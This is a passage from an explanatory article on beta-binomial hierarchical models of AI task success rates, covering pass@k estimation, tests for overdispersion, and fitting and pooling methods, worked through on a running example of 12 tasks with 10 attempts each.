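# Hierarchical beta-binomial models for AI success rates across tasks and attempt budgets

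## What repeated attempts on a set of tasks can show

A hierarchical beta-binomial model is a statistical model of success counts that come in groups. In AI evaluations, each group is a task, such as writing a program, breaking into a simulated network, or answering a question that takes several searches. The same system can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so evaluators often run it several times on each task and count the successes. The model gives each task its own success probability and describes how those probabilities vary across tasks. Evaluators use it to estimate the uncertainty in a success rate and to predict how often a system would succeed with more attempts.

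An attempt, in what follows, is one independent run of the AI system at one task, which ends in success or failure. The running example is an invented data set of 12 tasks with 10 attempts each. In ascending order, the numbers of successes are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10

The total is 30 successes in 120 attempts, or 25%. Figures worked out from these counts are own arithmetic.

### One average, different task sets

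An average success rate of 25% can come from very different success rates on individual tasks. The system might have a 25% chance of solving each of the 12 tasks, or it might always solve three of them and never solve the other nine. In either case, a user who gets a single try at a randomly chosen task has a 25% chance of success.

The two sets of tasks give different results once the system may try again. The attempt budget, k, is the number of attempts the system gets at a task where one success is enough. The probability of at least one success within that budget is pass@k, so pass@1 is the success rate. With 12 tasks that each have a 25% success rate, pass@10 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same values, 0.25 for pass@1 and 0.94 for pass@10, for one problem on which 50 of 200 samples pass, and they are correct for a single problem. With three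 tasks the system always solves and nine it never solves, pass@10 is still 25%, and a larger budget would not raise it.

The running data lie between these cases. Seven of the 12 tasks had at least one success in ten attempts, which is 58%. For budgets up to the number of recorded attempts there is an unbiased estimator, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

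1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets of the recorded attempts that contain no success. The evaluator then averages the estimates over the tasks.

| Attempt budget | 12 equal tasks | 3 always solved, 9 never | Estimate from the running data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 25% | 47% |
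| 10 | 94% | 25% | 58% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 25% | requires a model |

Real evaluations show the same pattern. Chen and his co-authors tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples. If each sample had a 28.8% chance of solving any problem, 100 samples per problem would have solved practically all of them (own arithmetic). The paper prints three of the problems, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the hardest of the three, 100 samples give about a 39% chance of at least one success (own arithmetic).

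*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out that a forecast comes out too high if it puts the mean accuracy into the pass@k formula for a single task. This happens because pass@k is a concave function of the success probability. For a given budget, the curve climbs steeply near zero and then flattens, so a task well above the mean raises the average pass@k by less than a task equally far below the mean lowers it. Applying the formula to each task's success probability and then averaging the results avoids this error. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) sets up the problem this way, which requires a description of how the probabilities are distributed.

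### The model in two lines

Two standard distributions supply the parts. The binomial distribution covers luck within a task. If the system has success probability θ at a task and makes n attempts, the probability of exactly s successes is

C(n, s) · θˢ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

The beta distribution covers differences between tasks. It is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, here the values of θ, with density

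θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

Its two parameters, α and β, are positive numbers. The divisor B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability equal to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The full model for task i is then

θᵢ ~ Beta(α, β)
sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

where "~" means "has the distribution". Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use these two lines for benchmark accuracy, with a further distribution over α and β on top. The model is hierarchical because the counts depend on the task probabilities, which in turn depend on α and β.

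A mean and a spread are easier to interpret than α and β. The mean success probability is μ = α/(α + β). The concentration is κ = α + β, and the larger it is, the closer the tasks' success probabilities lie to the mean. The intraclass correlation, ρ = 1/(κ + 1), ranges from near 0, when tasks are almost equally difficult, to near 1, when almost every task is either certain to be solved or impossible. It is both the share of a single outcome's variance that comes from differences between tasks and the correlation between two attempts at the same task when its difficulty is unknown.

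Nobody observes θ directly. Averaging the binomial formula over all the values that θ could take gives the beta-binomial distribution, in which θ no longer appears:

P(s successes in n attempts) = C(n, s) · B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

The mean count is nμ and its variance is

nμ(1 − μ) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance of a binomial with one shared success probability. The bracket is the factor by which differences between tasks increase that variance. Statisticians call the excess variance overdispersion.

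Beta(0.25, 0.75) describes the running data well. It is close to the maximum-likelihood fit and has convenient values, with μ = 0.25, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Differences between tasks then account for half the variance of a single outcome. With ten attempts per task, the formula gives a count variance of 10.3. The sample variance of the 12 counts is 11.7, whereas the expected variance would be only 1.9 if every task had the same success rate. Five of the 12 tasks have no successes, compared with an expected 5.5 under Beta(0.25, 0.75) and 0.7 under equal success rates.

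Kadane (2016), in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables*, credits the beta-binomial model to Skellam, who proposed in 1948 to give the probability in the binomial a beta distribution. Skellam applied it to chromosomes of *Brassica*, a group of plants in the mustard family. Elmore (2020) reworks the data in *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables*. Each of 337 cell nuclei had between zero and three associated chromosome pairs. The nuclei correspond to tasks and the pairs to attempts. In Skellam's data, 122 nuclei had two associated pairs and 80 had three. A binomial with one shared probability gives 143 and 66, while the beta-binomial gives 128 and 78.

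### What the shape of the beta means for a task set

If α and β are both greater than 1, the beta density has a single hump, and most tasks are about equally hard for the system. If both are less than 1, the density is U-shaped, and the system nearly always fails some tasks and nearly always solves others. If α is below 1 and β is at least 1, the density is a reversed J, with many tasks' success rates near zero and progressively fewer towards one. If β is below 1 and α is at least 1, the density is J-shaped, and the system has almost mastered the task set.

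The Beta(0.25, 0.75) distribution is U-shaped, with more tasks near 0 than near 1. About 51% of tasks have a success probability below 0.1, including 28% below 0.01, and about 6% have one above 0.9. Although the mean is 0.25, only about 7% of tasks fall between 0.2 and 0.3.

Such shapes occur in practice. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran several language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Each model attempted each task ten times. On most tasks the models passed every time or failed every time, and intermediate success rates were rare. The team therefore gave each task its own beta-distributed success rate, specified by a mean and a concentration, as above. They also concluded that tasks at either extreme do little to distinguish one system from another.

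Fitted beta-binomials may underestimate pass@k. Elmore, citing Kuk's work on birth defects in laboratory animals, reports that they often concentrate probability at the extremes and tend to underestimate the risk that at least one fetus in a litter has a defect. If a litter corresponds to a task and a fetus to an attempt, that risk corresponds to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The tendency may not carry over to AI tasks, but it is a reason to check the fit at zero successes in particular.

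### Which tasks, and which uncertainty

"The success rate" can mean the average over the 12 tasks actually tested or the average over the task population, the wider class of tasks that the 12 are supposed to represent. Longjohn and colleagues use the first meaning when they define their unweighted benchmark score as the mean of the success probabilities of the listed tasks. In the model, μ is the population average. Enough further attempts at the same 12 tasks would settle the first average but not the second, since another 12 tasks might be harder. Whether the tested tasks represent the population depends on how they were chosen, which cannot be learned from the model.

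A dangerous-capability estimate has to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process that the model describes. For example, a system with a known 50% chance of succeeding at a task may still succeed in three of ten attempts, or seven. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about that process, such as the values of α and β when only 12 tasks are available to estimate them. More data reduce only the epistemic part. Uncertainty about a task's difficulty is aleatory if the task is yet to be drawn from the population, but epistemic if the task is already in the set, because its difficulty is then a fixed number that nobody knows exactly.

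### Three assumptions

The model assumes that attempts at a task are independent once the task's success probability θ is known, so the first result then carries no further information about the second. Before θ is known, a success on the first attempt suggests that the task is easy and raises expectations for the second. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which applies a beta-binomial to repeated answers from language models, gives conditionally independent and identically distributed samples as the condition for the standard pass@k formula. A system that keeps notes from one attempt to the next would break the independence assumption.

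The success probability on a task must also stay constant across attempts. In practice, every attempt at the task must use the same system version, prompt, tools and time limit.

The last assumption is that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their labels carry no information about their difficulty. The tasks can differ in difficulty, but the assumption fails if the evaluator knows beforehand which ones are harder. For example, GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, and Luettgau and colleagues include the level in the formula for the mean instead of treating all 165 tasks alike.

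The same notion, applied to the attempts at one task, partly justifies the model. Kadane explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, if the order of the outcomes carries no information and the series could continue indefinitely, the success count is a mixture of binomials. These fairly weak assumptions therefore imply a hidden success probability with some distribution. They don't imply that the distribution is a beta, which evaluators choose largely because it keeps the formulas simple.

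### Why one attempt per task is not enough

Suppose the evaluator had spent the 120 attempts on 120 different tasks, one each. With n = 1 the beta-binomial formula reduces to

P(success) = B(α + 1, β) / B(α, β) = α/(α + β) = μ

and κ has dropped out. Each outcome is a plain coin flip with probability μ. Beta(0.25, 0.75), with its many hopeless tasks, and Beta(25, 75), under which nearly all tasks lie between 0.15 and 0.35, predict exactly the same data. The variance formula leads to the same result, because the term (n − 1)ρ vanishes. A larger benchmark does not help. Ten thousand single attempts would fix μ very precisely and contain no information about κ, so on their own they cannot support a prediction of pass@10.

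Detecting the spread in success rates takes at least two attempts per task. The probability that both succeed is μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). With a mean of 25%, this is 6% if all tasks are equal and 16% if their success rates follow Beta(0.25, 0.75). An evaluator with enough tasks can tell the two cases apart by counting double successes. Ten attempts per task separate them far better, but luck alone will also make some counts higher than others, so a formal test is needed to determine whether the differences among the 12 counts are larger than luck would produce.

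## Testing whether the tasks share one success rate

The usual tests share the null hypothesis that all 12 tasks have the same success probability p, so even counts of 0 and 10 differ only by chance. The estimate of p is then the pooled rate, p̂ = 30/120 = 0.25. Each test measures how far the counts depart from a binomial distribution with that rate.

### Pearson's chi-square

Pearson's statistic adds up the squared deviations, each in units of the binomial variance:

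X² = Σ (sᵢ − nᵢp̂)² / [nᵢp̂(1 − p̂)]

In the running data, every task has an expected count of 2.5 and a binomial variance of 1.875. The squared deviations add up to 129, so X² = 129/1.875 = 68.8. If the tasks shared one success rate, X² would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of tasks because p̂ is estimated from the same data. A variable with that distribution exceeds 19.7 only 5% of the time, and the probability that it reaches 68.8 is about 2 in 10 billion.

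The dispersion statistic is X² divided by its degrees of freedom. It should be near 1 if the tasks share one success rate, but here it is 6.25. The statistic estimates the beta-binomial's variance factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and solving for ρ gives 0.58, not far from the 0.5 of Beta(0.25, 0.75). In *Dispersion tests in generalised linear mixed-effects models*, de Souza Leite, Rettelbach and Hartig point out that the p-value does not measure the strength of the deviation, and that in a very large sample even a trivial deviation can be significant. They advise looking at the dispersion statistic first.

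### Tarone's Z

Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived a test that is asymptotically optimal if the alternative to the binomial is a beta-binomial. With

E = Σ (sᵢ − nᵢp̂)² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

the statistic is

Z = (E − Σnᵢ) / √(2Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1))

For the running data, E is 688, the total number of attempts is 120 and the denominator is √2160, or 46.5, so Z = (688 − 120)/46.5 = 12.2. Under equal success rates, Z is approximately standard normal. Only large positive values indicate differences between tasks, so the 5% cut-off is 1.645. The R function in O'Neill's *Tarone.test* reports a two-sided p-value. An evaluator interested only in overdispersion should halve it when Z is positive.

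When all tasks have the same number of attempts, E is n times X², so the two tests rank data sets identically. With 12 tasks and ten attempts each, the cut-off of 1.645 for Z corresponds to X² = 19.6, almost the same as Pearson's cut-off of 19.7. Far out in the tail, the two approximations give very different p-values. For the running data, the normal distribution gives a p-value near 10⁻³⁴ and the chi-square gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but neither figure is reliable. With unequal numbers of attempts, the tests can rank data sets differently, because Pearson's statistic divides each squared deviation by nᵢ and Tarone's does not.

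### The likelihood ratio and the boundary

The third test fits a binomial and a beta-binomial and compares their maximised log-likelihoods:

LR = 2(L_BB − L_B)

The running data give a likelihood ratio statistic of about 43.7. The beta-binomial has one extra parameter, so Wilks' theorem would give a chi-square reference distribution with 1 degree of freedom. *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin, 2025) explains that the theorem assumes the true parameter value lies in the interior of the permitted range. Equal success rates correspond to ρ = 0, which is on the boundary because a beta-binomial cannot have a negative ρ.

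Suppose the tasks share one success rate and there are many of them. About half the time, luck makes the counts slightly more variable than a binomial predicts, so the estimate of ρ is positive and LR behaves like a chi-square variable with 1 degree of freedom. The rest of the time, the counts are slightly less variable than predicted, so the best available estimate is ρ = 0, the two models coincide, and LR is exactly zero. LR should therefore be compared with an equal mixture of a point mass at zero and a chi-square with 1 degree of freedom, a result that Bertinelli Salucci and her co-authors trace to Chernoff's 1954 work. *Likelihood ratio test for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (2017) gives the same limit for the general case of testing whether one quantity varies between groups.

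The evaluator halves the ordinary p-value, which lowers the 5% cut-off from 3.84 to 2.71. Keeping 3.84 would make this a 2.5% test and miss some real differences. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) mentions another solution, enlarging the parameter space until the usual limit holds again. Here, the enlarged model would also allow slightly negative correlations between attempts.

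With only 12 tasks, the mixture is a rough approximation. The estimate of ρ is zero whenever Tarone's Z is zero or negative, which in this design means X² ≤ 12. A chi-square variable with 11 degrees of freedom is that small about 64% of the time (own arithmetic), rather than the 50% in the mixture. The difference could affect the conclusion for a test statistic of 3, but not for one of 43.7.

Young-Xu and Chan (2008), in *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, recommend caution with the likelihood-ratio test for this reason and suggest combining it with Tarone's Z. They cite earlier work that found Z to be the more sensitive test.

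### Small expected counts and the parametric bootstrap

The chi-square approximation assumes that each task's deviation is roughly normal. A common rule of thumb is to use it only when each group has at least five expected successes and five expected failures. The running data don't meet this condition, because each task has 2.5 expected successes and 7.5 expected failures.

How much this matters depends on the success rate. De Souza Leite and colleagues simulated binomial data with ten trials per observation, the same number as in the running example. Pearson's test at the 5% level gave false alarms about 4% of the time, which is slightly below the target but usable. For Poisson counts with very low event rates, the false alarm rate was much too high and did not settle at 5% even with 10,000 observations. In *χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance*, Perkins, Tygert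 and Ward (2011) attribute misreported significance to a related weakness of Pearson's statistic, which is that it divides by expected values close to zero. They argue that fast computers make the problem avoidable.

The parametric bootstrap is one such remedy. It replaces the theoretical reference distribution with a simulated one:

1. Estimate the shared rate (p̂ = 0.25) and compute the chosen statistic from the real data (X² = 68.8).
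2. Draw 12 new counts from a binomial with ten attempts and success probability 0.25.
3. Re-estimate the shared rate from the simulated counts and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Add one to the number of simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of simulations plus one. The result is the p-value.

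The same steps work for Z and LR, and make the half-and-half mixture unnecessary. Simulated data sets will almost never reach 68.8, so the data in the running example would get the smallest possible p-value, 1/10,000. In the comparison by de Souza Leite and colleagues, the bootstrap version of Pearson's test had false alarm rates of 5% to 6% for binomial data, except at the lowest and highest success rates simulated. They used 250 simulations per test. That is enough to decide at the 5% level, but the p-value cannot fall below 0.004 (own arithmetic).

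### Three successes in 120 attempts

Dangerous-capability evaluations often produce very few successes. Suppose the 12 tasks had yielded three successes instead of 30. The bootstrap becomes awkward here, since about 5% of the simulated data sets would contain no successes at all and leave X² undefined. An exact test avoids this by holding the total fixed. If all tasks are equal, every way of placing the three successes among the 120 attempts is equally likely, whatever the value of p. There are C(120, 3) = 280,840 ways, and counting them by pattern gives the following (own arithmetic):

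| Where the successes fall | Ways | Probability if tasks are equal | X² | Chi-square p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one task | 1,440 | 0.005 | 33.8 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| Two on one task, one on another | 59,400 | 0.21 | 17.4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| On three different tasks | 220,000 | 0.78 | 9.2 | 0.60 | 1 |

The chi-square approximation exaggerates the evidence in the top row by a factor of 13. Tarone's Z exaggerates it even more. Its value for that pattern is 4.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about one in a million under a standard normal distribution.

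Only the first pattern can reject equal success rates at the 5% level. In a task population with a mean success rate of 2.5% and ρ = 0.1, three successes fall on a single task only 14% of the time, so the test misses the real differences between tasks in the other 86% of cases. If the tasks shared one success rate, the test would fail to reject 99.5% of the time. A non-significant result therefore hardly changes the odds between equal rates and differences of this size. If ρ = 0.5, the test detects the differences 69% of the time (own arithmetic).

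Reporting only "not significant" also discards information. Three successes on three different tasks are 34 times as probable under equal rates as under ρ = 0.5, but only 2.3 times as probable as under ρ = 0.1. The data are therefore strong evidence against a very large spread but weak evidence against a moderate one.

### How many tasks and how many attempts

The power of a test is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the null is false. For Tarone's Z, a rough guide follows from the beta-binomial variance. With n attempts at each of m tasks, the average value of Z is approximately

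ρ · √(m · n(n − 1)/2)

The expression under the root is the number of pairs of attempts at the same task. Twelve tasks with ten attempts contain 540 such pairs, which for ρ = 0.5 predicts a Z of 11.6, close to the 12.2 observed. Other ways of spending 120 attempts compare as follows (own arithmetic):

| Tasks × attempts | Same-task pairs | Average Z if ρ = 0.1 | Average Z if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
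| 120 × 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 60 × 2 | 60 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 24 × 5 | 240 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 12 × 10 | 540 | 2.3 | 11.6 |

Any of the repeated designs will usually detect a ρ of 0.5. If ρ is 0.1, even 12 tasks with ten attempts each will detect it only about half the time, because the skewness of Z and the need to estimate p̂ reduce the advantage the table suggests. The formula is also unreliable when successes are rare, as in the three-success example, where Z can take only three values.

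Published simulations show the same dependence on both dimensions, although the closest one concerns a different test. *Testing the binomial fixed effects logit model* examines binomial dispersion in panel data, where the same units supply counts in several periods. In one of its settings with 10% overdispersion, increasing the number of periods from two to ten raised the rejection rate from 8% to 13% with 100 units and from 17% to 36% with 500 units. At 50% overdispersion and 100 units, the same increase in periods raised the rate from 50% to 93%.

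Detecting spread among tasks and estimating their average success rate call for different designs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show that for a fixed total number of attempts, the estimate of the average is most precise with as many tasks as possible and few attempts at each. Yet their estimates of the intraclass correlation needed 8 to 16 attempts per task to settle on structured tasks, and at least 32 on complex reasoning tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, found two or three runs sufficient on 99 coding problems. The difference is plausible because about 80% of those problems were solved in every run or in none, so runs after the second would add little information. They also sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, so two or three runs may be too few elsewhere.

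### Test first, or always fit the hierarchical model?

Young-Xu and Chan hold that an analyst must first test whether the data are overdispersed enough for the beta-binomial to fit better than the binomial. If they are not, the binomial is adequate and avoids the beta-binomial's extra parameter, which is hard to estimate from a dozen tasks. The test also needs no prior distribution for the spread.

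A significant result can also be a sign of a fault in the model or the evaluation. De Souza Leite and colleagues advise analysts to look for missing predictors and other faults in the model before they switch to a distribution with more variance, because switching too soon can hide the real problem. In an AI evaluation, for example, a broken tool might affect four of the tasks, and an evaluator who went straight to the hierarchical model could mistake the fault for ordinary variation in difficulty.

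The opposing view is that few evaluators would believe the null hypothesis of equal success rates in the first place. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models and estimated intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a positive estimate of the variance between problems for every model. Nobody seriously doubts that success rates differ in such data, so there is no need to test whether they are equal. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* accordingly fits the beta-binomial to the success counts with no preliminary test.

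Wrongly accepting equal rates can also lead to false alarms and standard errors that are too small. Morel (2014), in *Overdispersion*, simulated 20 subjects with five outcomes each and a correlation of 0.3 between a subject's outcomes. A test of the average rate that ignored the correlation gave false alarms 16% of the time instead of 5%. Tarone's test would usually detect a correlation that large. In the same design, it would often miss a correlation of 0.1, which would still raise the false alarm rate to about 10% (own arithmetic). Small correlations matter more as groups get larger. Young-Xu and Chan pooled 41 groups of patients, typically with several dozen patients each, and their fitted parameters imply a correlation of only 0.027 (own arithmetic). Allowing for it still raised the standard error of the average from 0.34 to 0.59 percentage points.

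Whether the tasks share one success rate matters even more for predictions at larger attempt budgets. With a mean success rate of 2.5%, pass@100 is 92% if all tasks share that rate and 44% if ρ = 0.1 (own arithmetic). Three successes in 120 attempts are rarely enough to distinguish the two cases.

Some analysts choose between models by predictive performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices who used a language model with novices who used only the internet. It fitted one set of models with independent effects for each of the trial's five tasks and another that partially pooled them. A hierarchical version performed better in leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on observations left out of the fit. Neither set assumed a single rate for all tasks, however, so the comparison does not test whether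 the tasks share one.

Evaluators who expect tasks to differ have little reason to use a test to choose the model. The shared-rate model is the limit of the beta-binomial as κ grows, so they can fit the beta-binomial and still find that the tasks are nearly alike. But the result can depend on the fitting method. If three successes fall on three different tasks, X² is below 12 and the maximum likelihood estimate of ρ is zero. The fitted model is then the plain binomial, with its pass@100 of 92%, which is the model they would have used after a test that did not reject a shared rate. A posterior distribution for the spread would still give ρ = 0.1 some weight, though how much depends partly on the prior.

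## Fitting the model and pooling information across tasks

The quickest ways to estimate α and β from the 12 counts return one value for each parameter. A full Bayesian fit takes longer but returns a distribution over the parameters, so later results can include the uncertainty about them.

### Method of moments

The method of moments finds the beta-binomial whose mean and variance match those of the observed counts. If every task has the same number of attempts, the steps are:

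1. Compute the mean success rate, μ̂ = 0.25, and the dispersion statistic, 6.25.
2. Solve 1 + (n − 1)ρ = 6.25 for ρ, as in the previous section, to get ρ̂ = 0.58.
3. Convert to κ̂ = 1/ρ̂ − 1 = 0.71, α̂ = μ̂κ̂ = 0.18 and β̂ = (1 − μ̂)κ̂ = 0.53.

The method can be done on a calculator, but it uses only the mean and variance of the counts, and it can return impossible values. If three successes fall on three different tasks, the counts vary less than a binomial predicts, so ρ̂ is −0.02 and κ̂ is negative. If three tasks have ten successes each and the other nine have none, ρ̂ is 1.10, although a correlation cannot exceed 1 (own arithmetic). When tasks have unequal numbers of attempts, the evaluator must also decide how much to weight each task.

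### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood looks for the α and β under which the observed counts are most probable. The function to maximise is the beta-binomial log-likelihood,

ℓ(α, β) = Σ [log B(α + sᵢ, β + nᵢ − sᵢ) − log B(α, β)]

The binomial coefficients drop out because they do not depend on α or β. The maximum has no closed form, so it has to be found numerically. The moment estimates are good starting values, and searching over log α and log β keeps both parameters positive. Tasks can have different numbers of attempts because each task enters the sum with its own nᵢ.

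| Fit to the running data | α | β | Mean | κ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of moments | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Rounded values used here | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The likelihood also gives an approximate 95% interval for κ. The evaluator maximises the likelihood over the mean at each trial value of κ and keeps the values whose maximised log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. For the running data, the interval extends from 0.3 to 2.8, which corresponds to ρ from 0.77 down to 0.26 (own arithmetic). Twelve tasks with ten attempts each therefore leave κ uncertain by a factor of about nine, even though the tests in the previous section overwhelmingly rejected equal success rates.

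### From α and β to each task's success rate

Once α and β have values, Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of each task's success probability. Up to a constant, it is the binomial probability of the count times the beta density:

θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ × θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1) = θ^(α+s−1)(1 − θ)^(β+n−s−1)

The right-hand side again has the form of a beta density, so

θᵢ | sᵢ ~ Beta(α + sᵢ, β + nᵢ − sᵢ)

The mean of this posterior distribution is (α + sᵢ)/(κ + nᵢ). Replacing α with κμ and rearranging turns the mean into a weighted average:

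posterior mean = [nᵢ/(nᵢ + κ)] · (sᵢ/nᵢ) + [κ/(nᵢ + κ)] · μ

The first term contains the task's own success rate, and the second contains the mean success rate across all tasks. Statisticians call this combination partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it pulls each task's estimate towards the common mean. κ acts as a number of attempts in the formula, so with κ = 1 the information from all the other tasks counts as much as one extra attempt at this one.

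With ten attempts per task, a task's own rate gets a weight of 10/11, or 0.91. The estimate is 0.25/11, or 0.023, for a task with no successes and 10.25/11, or 0.93, for a task with ten. The true rate for a task with no successes could still be much higher than 2.3%, since its posterior, Beta(0.25, 10.75), gives a 5% chance that the success probability exceeds 11% (own arithmetic).

With two attempts per task, the weight on the task's own rate falls to 2/3, and the estimates move further towards the mean.

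| Result at a task | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 2.3% | 25% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 48% | 25% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 8.3% | 25% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 42% | 25% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 75% | 25% |

Treating the tasks as unrelated (no pooling) corresponds to κ = 0, and treating them as equally hard (complete pooling) corresponds to an infinite κ.

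### How much pooling helps

The benefit of partial pooling depends on κ and on the number of attempts. If the task probabilities follow Beta(0.25, 0.75) and the evaluator knows this, then with ten attempts per task, the root-mean-square error of a task's estimate is 9.7 percentage points without pooling, 31 with complete pooling and 9.2 with partial pooling. With two attempts, the errors are 22, 31 and 18 points (own arithmetic). Partial pooling is the most accurate in both cases, but it hardly improves on the raw rates at ten attempts and helps much more when the evaluator can run only two or three attempts per task.

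When the units are nearly alike, complete pooling gives better estimates than the raw rates. Bob Carpenter's tutorial on repeated binary trials for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, uses a well-known baseball example with the number of hits by 18 players in their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. It keeps the rest of the season to check predictions. Under complete pooling, every player has an estimated success rate of 27%. Without pooling, the estimates range from 17% to 40%, which Carpenter considers almost certainly too wide a range, given what is known about baseball.

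The method of moments gives κ ≈ 370 for the baseball data, so a player's own 45 at-bats get a weight of only 11%. The root-mean-square error against each player's rate over the rest of the season is 6.9 percentage points for the raw rates, 4.0 for complete pooling and 3.8 for partial pooling (own arithmetic). AI tasks usually differ far more in success rate than professional baseball players do, so complete pooling is a poor choice for AI tasks.

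The tutorial's version of no pooling also inflates success rates in evaluations with many failures. It gives each player a separate uniform prior, which looks neutral but makes the estimate for each unit (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a task with no successes in ten attempts, that is 8.3%, nearly four times the partially pooled estimate. Applying the formula to all 12 tasks in the running data, with ten attempts per task, raises the average from 25% to 29% (own arithmetic).

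Pooling can mislead if the tasks are not exchangeable. Suppose the evaluator already knows that four of the 12 tasks are much harder than the others. Pulling the estimates for those four towards the overall mean makes them too high, so each group of tasks needs its own mean.

### What plugging in α and β leaves out

Empirical Bayes estimates α and β from the data and then inserts the estimates into the posterior formula. It takes almost no computation and usually gives sensible point estimates. But it treats the estimates of α and β as the true values, so it leaves out the uncertainty in them.

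In the running example, the estimate for a task with no successes is about 1.0% at the lower end of the interval for κ, with κ = 0.3 and the best-fitting mean for that value, and 4.8% at the upper end, with κ = 2.8 (own arithmetic). Empirical Bayes gives 2.3%, with an interval that accounts only for chance variation in the ten attempts at that task. It leaves out even more uncertainty for quantities that depend directly on the population, such as the expected success rate on a new task.

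The problem shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With several hundred tasks, the data determine α and β closely enough that plugging in their estimates changes little. More attempts at the same 12 tasks would help much less, because we would still have only 12 success probabilities to estimate the shape of the distribution from.

### Full Bayes and Markov chain Monte Carlo

A full Bayesian analysis gives α and β a prior distribution, called the hyperprior, which the next section covers, and computes the joint posterior of α, β and all the task probabilities. This posterior has no closed form, but Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can approximate it by generating a random sequence of parameter values. In the long run, the fraction of those values that fall in any region approaches the region's posterior probability.

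Longjohn and colleagues fit the beta-binomial with a Gibbs sampler, a type of MCMC that updates some of the unknowns while holding the others fixed. Each round has the following steps:

1. Given the current α and β, draw each task's θ from Beta(α + sᵢ, β + nᵢ − sᵢ).
2. Given the θs and β, draw a new α. Its distribution is not a standard one, so they use slice sampling, which picks a random height under the density curve and then a random point among those where the curve lies above that height.
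3. Draw a new β in the same way.

The evaluator runs thousands of rounds and discards the early ones, when the sequence was still moving away from its starting point. Each remaining round contains a complete set of plausible values. To find the uncertainty in the average success rate, for example, the evaluator computes the average in each round and measures how much it varies across rounds. That variation includes the uncertainty about α and β.

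Longjohn and colleagues compared this model with the bootstrap, which resamples the test items, on a benchmark of 19 image-classification tasks. They had no item-level results, so they simulated data to match the accuracies on the public leaderboard. The two methods barely differed. For the leading model, both gave an average accuracy of 68.0%, with an interval of 67.8% to 68.1% from the bootstrap and 67.7% to 68.2% from the hierarchical model. The shrinkage formula predicts this agreement because each task had at least 711 test items, so a task's own rate would get a weight of at least 97% even if κ were 20 (own arithmetic). The result is therefore weak evidence about agent evaluations with ten attempts per task.

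A second example in the paper appears to show a larger benefit. Two models each answer 200 questions in one task, 10,000 in a second and 20,000 in a third. Both get exactly half right in every task, except that model B gets 115 of the 200 right in the first. Model B is truly better at that task, but the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero. The hierarchical model's interval correctly excludes zero.

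Much of this success comes from the prior. Longjohn and colleagues gave each model a prior equivalent to about 4,000 answers, centred on 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B, so the priors already favoured B. If both had been centred on 50%, the interval for A minus B would have run from about −1.0 to +0.8 percentage points and included zero (own arithmetic). The example shows how strongly a prior can steady the estimate for a small task, but not that pooling alone would have found the better model.

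### Normally distributed log-odds

The beta distribution's main rival is a normal distribution for the log-odds of success, log(θ/(1 − θ)). Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so a normal distribution suits them. The model is

zᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1)
ηᵢ = m + τzᵢ
θᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−ηᵢ))
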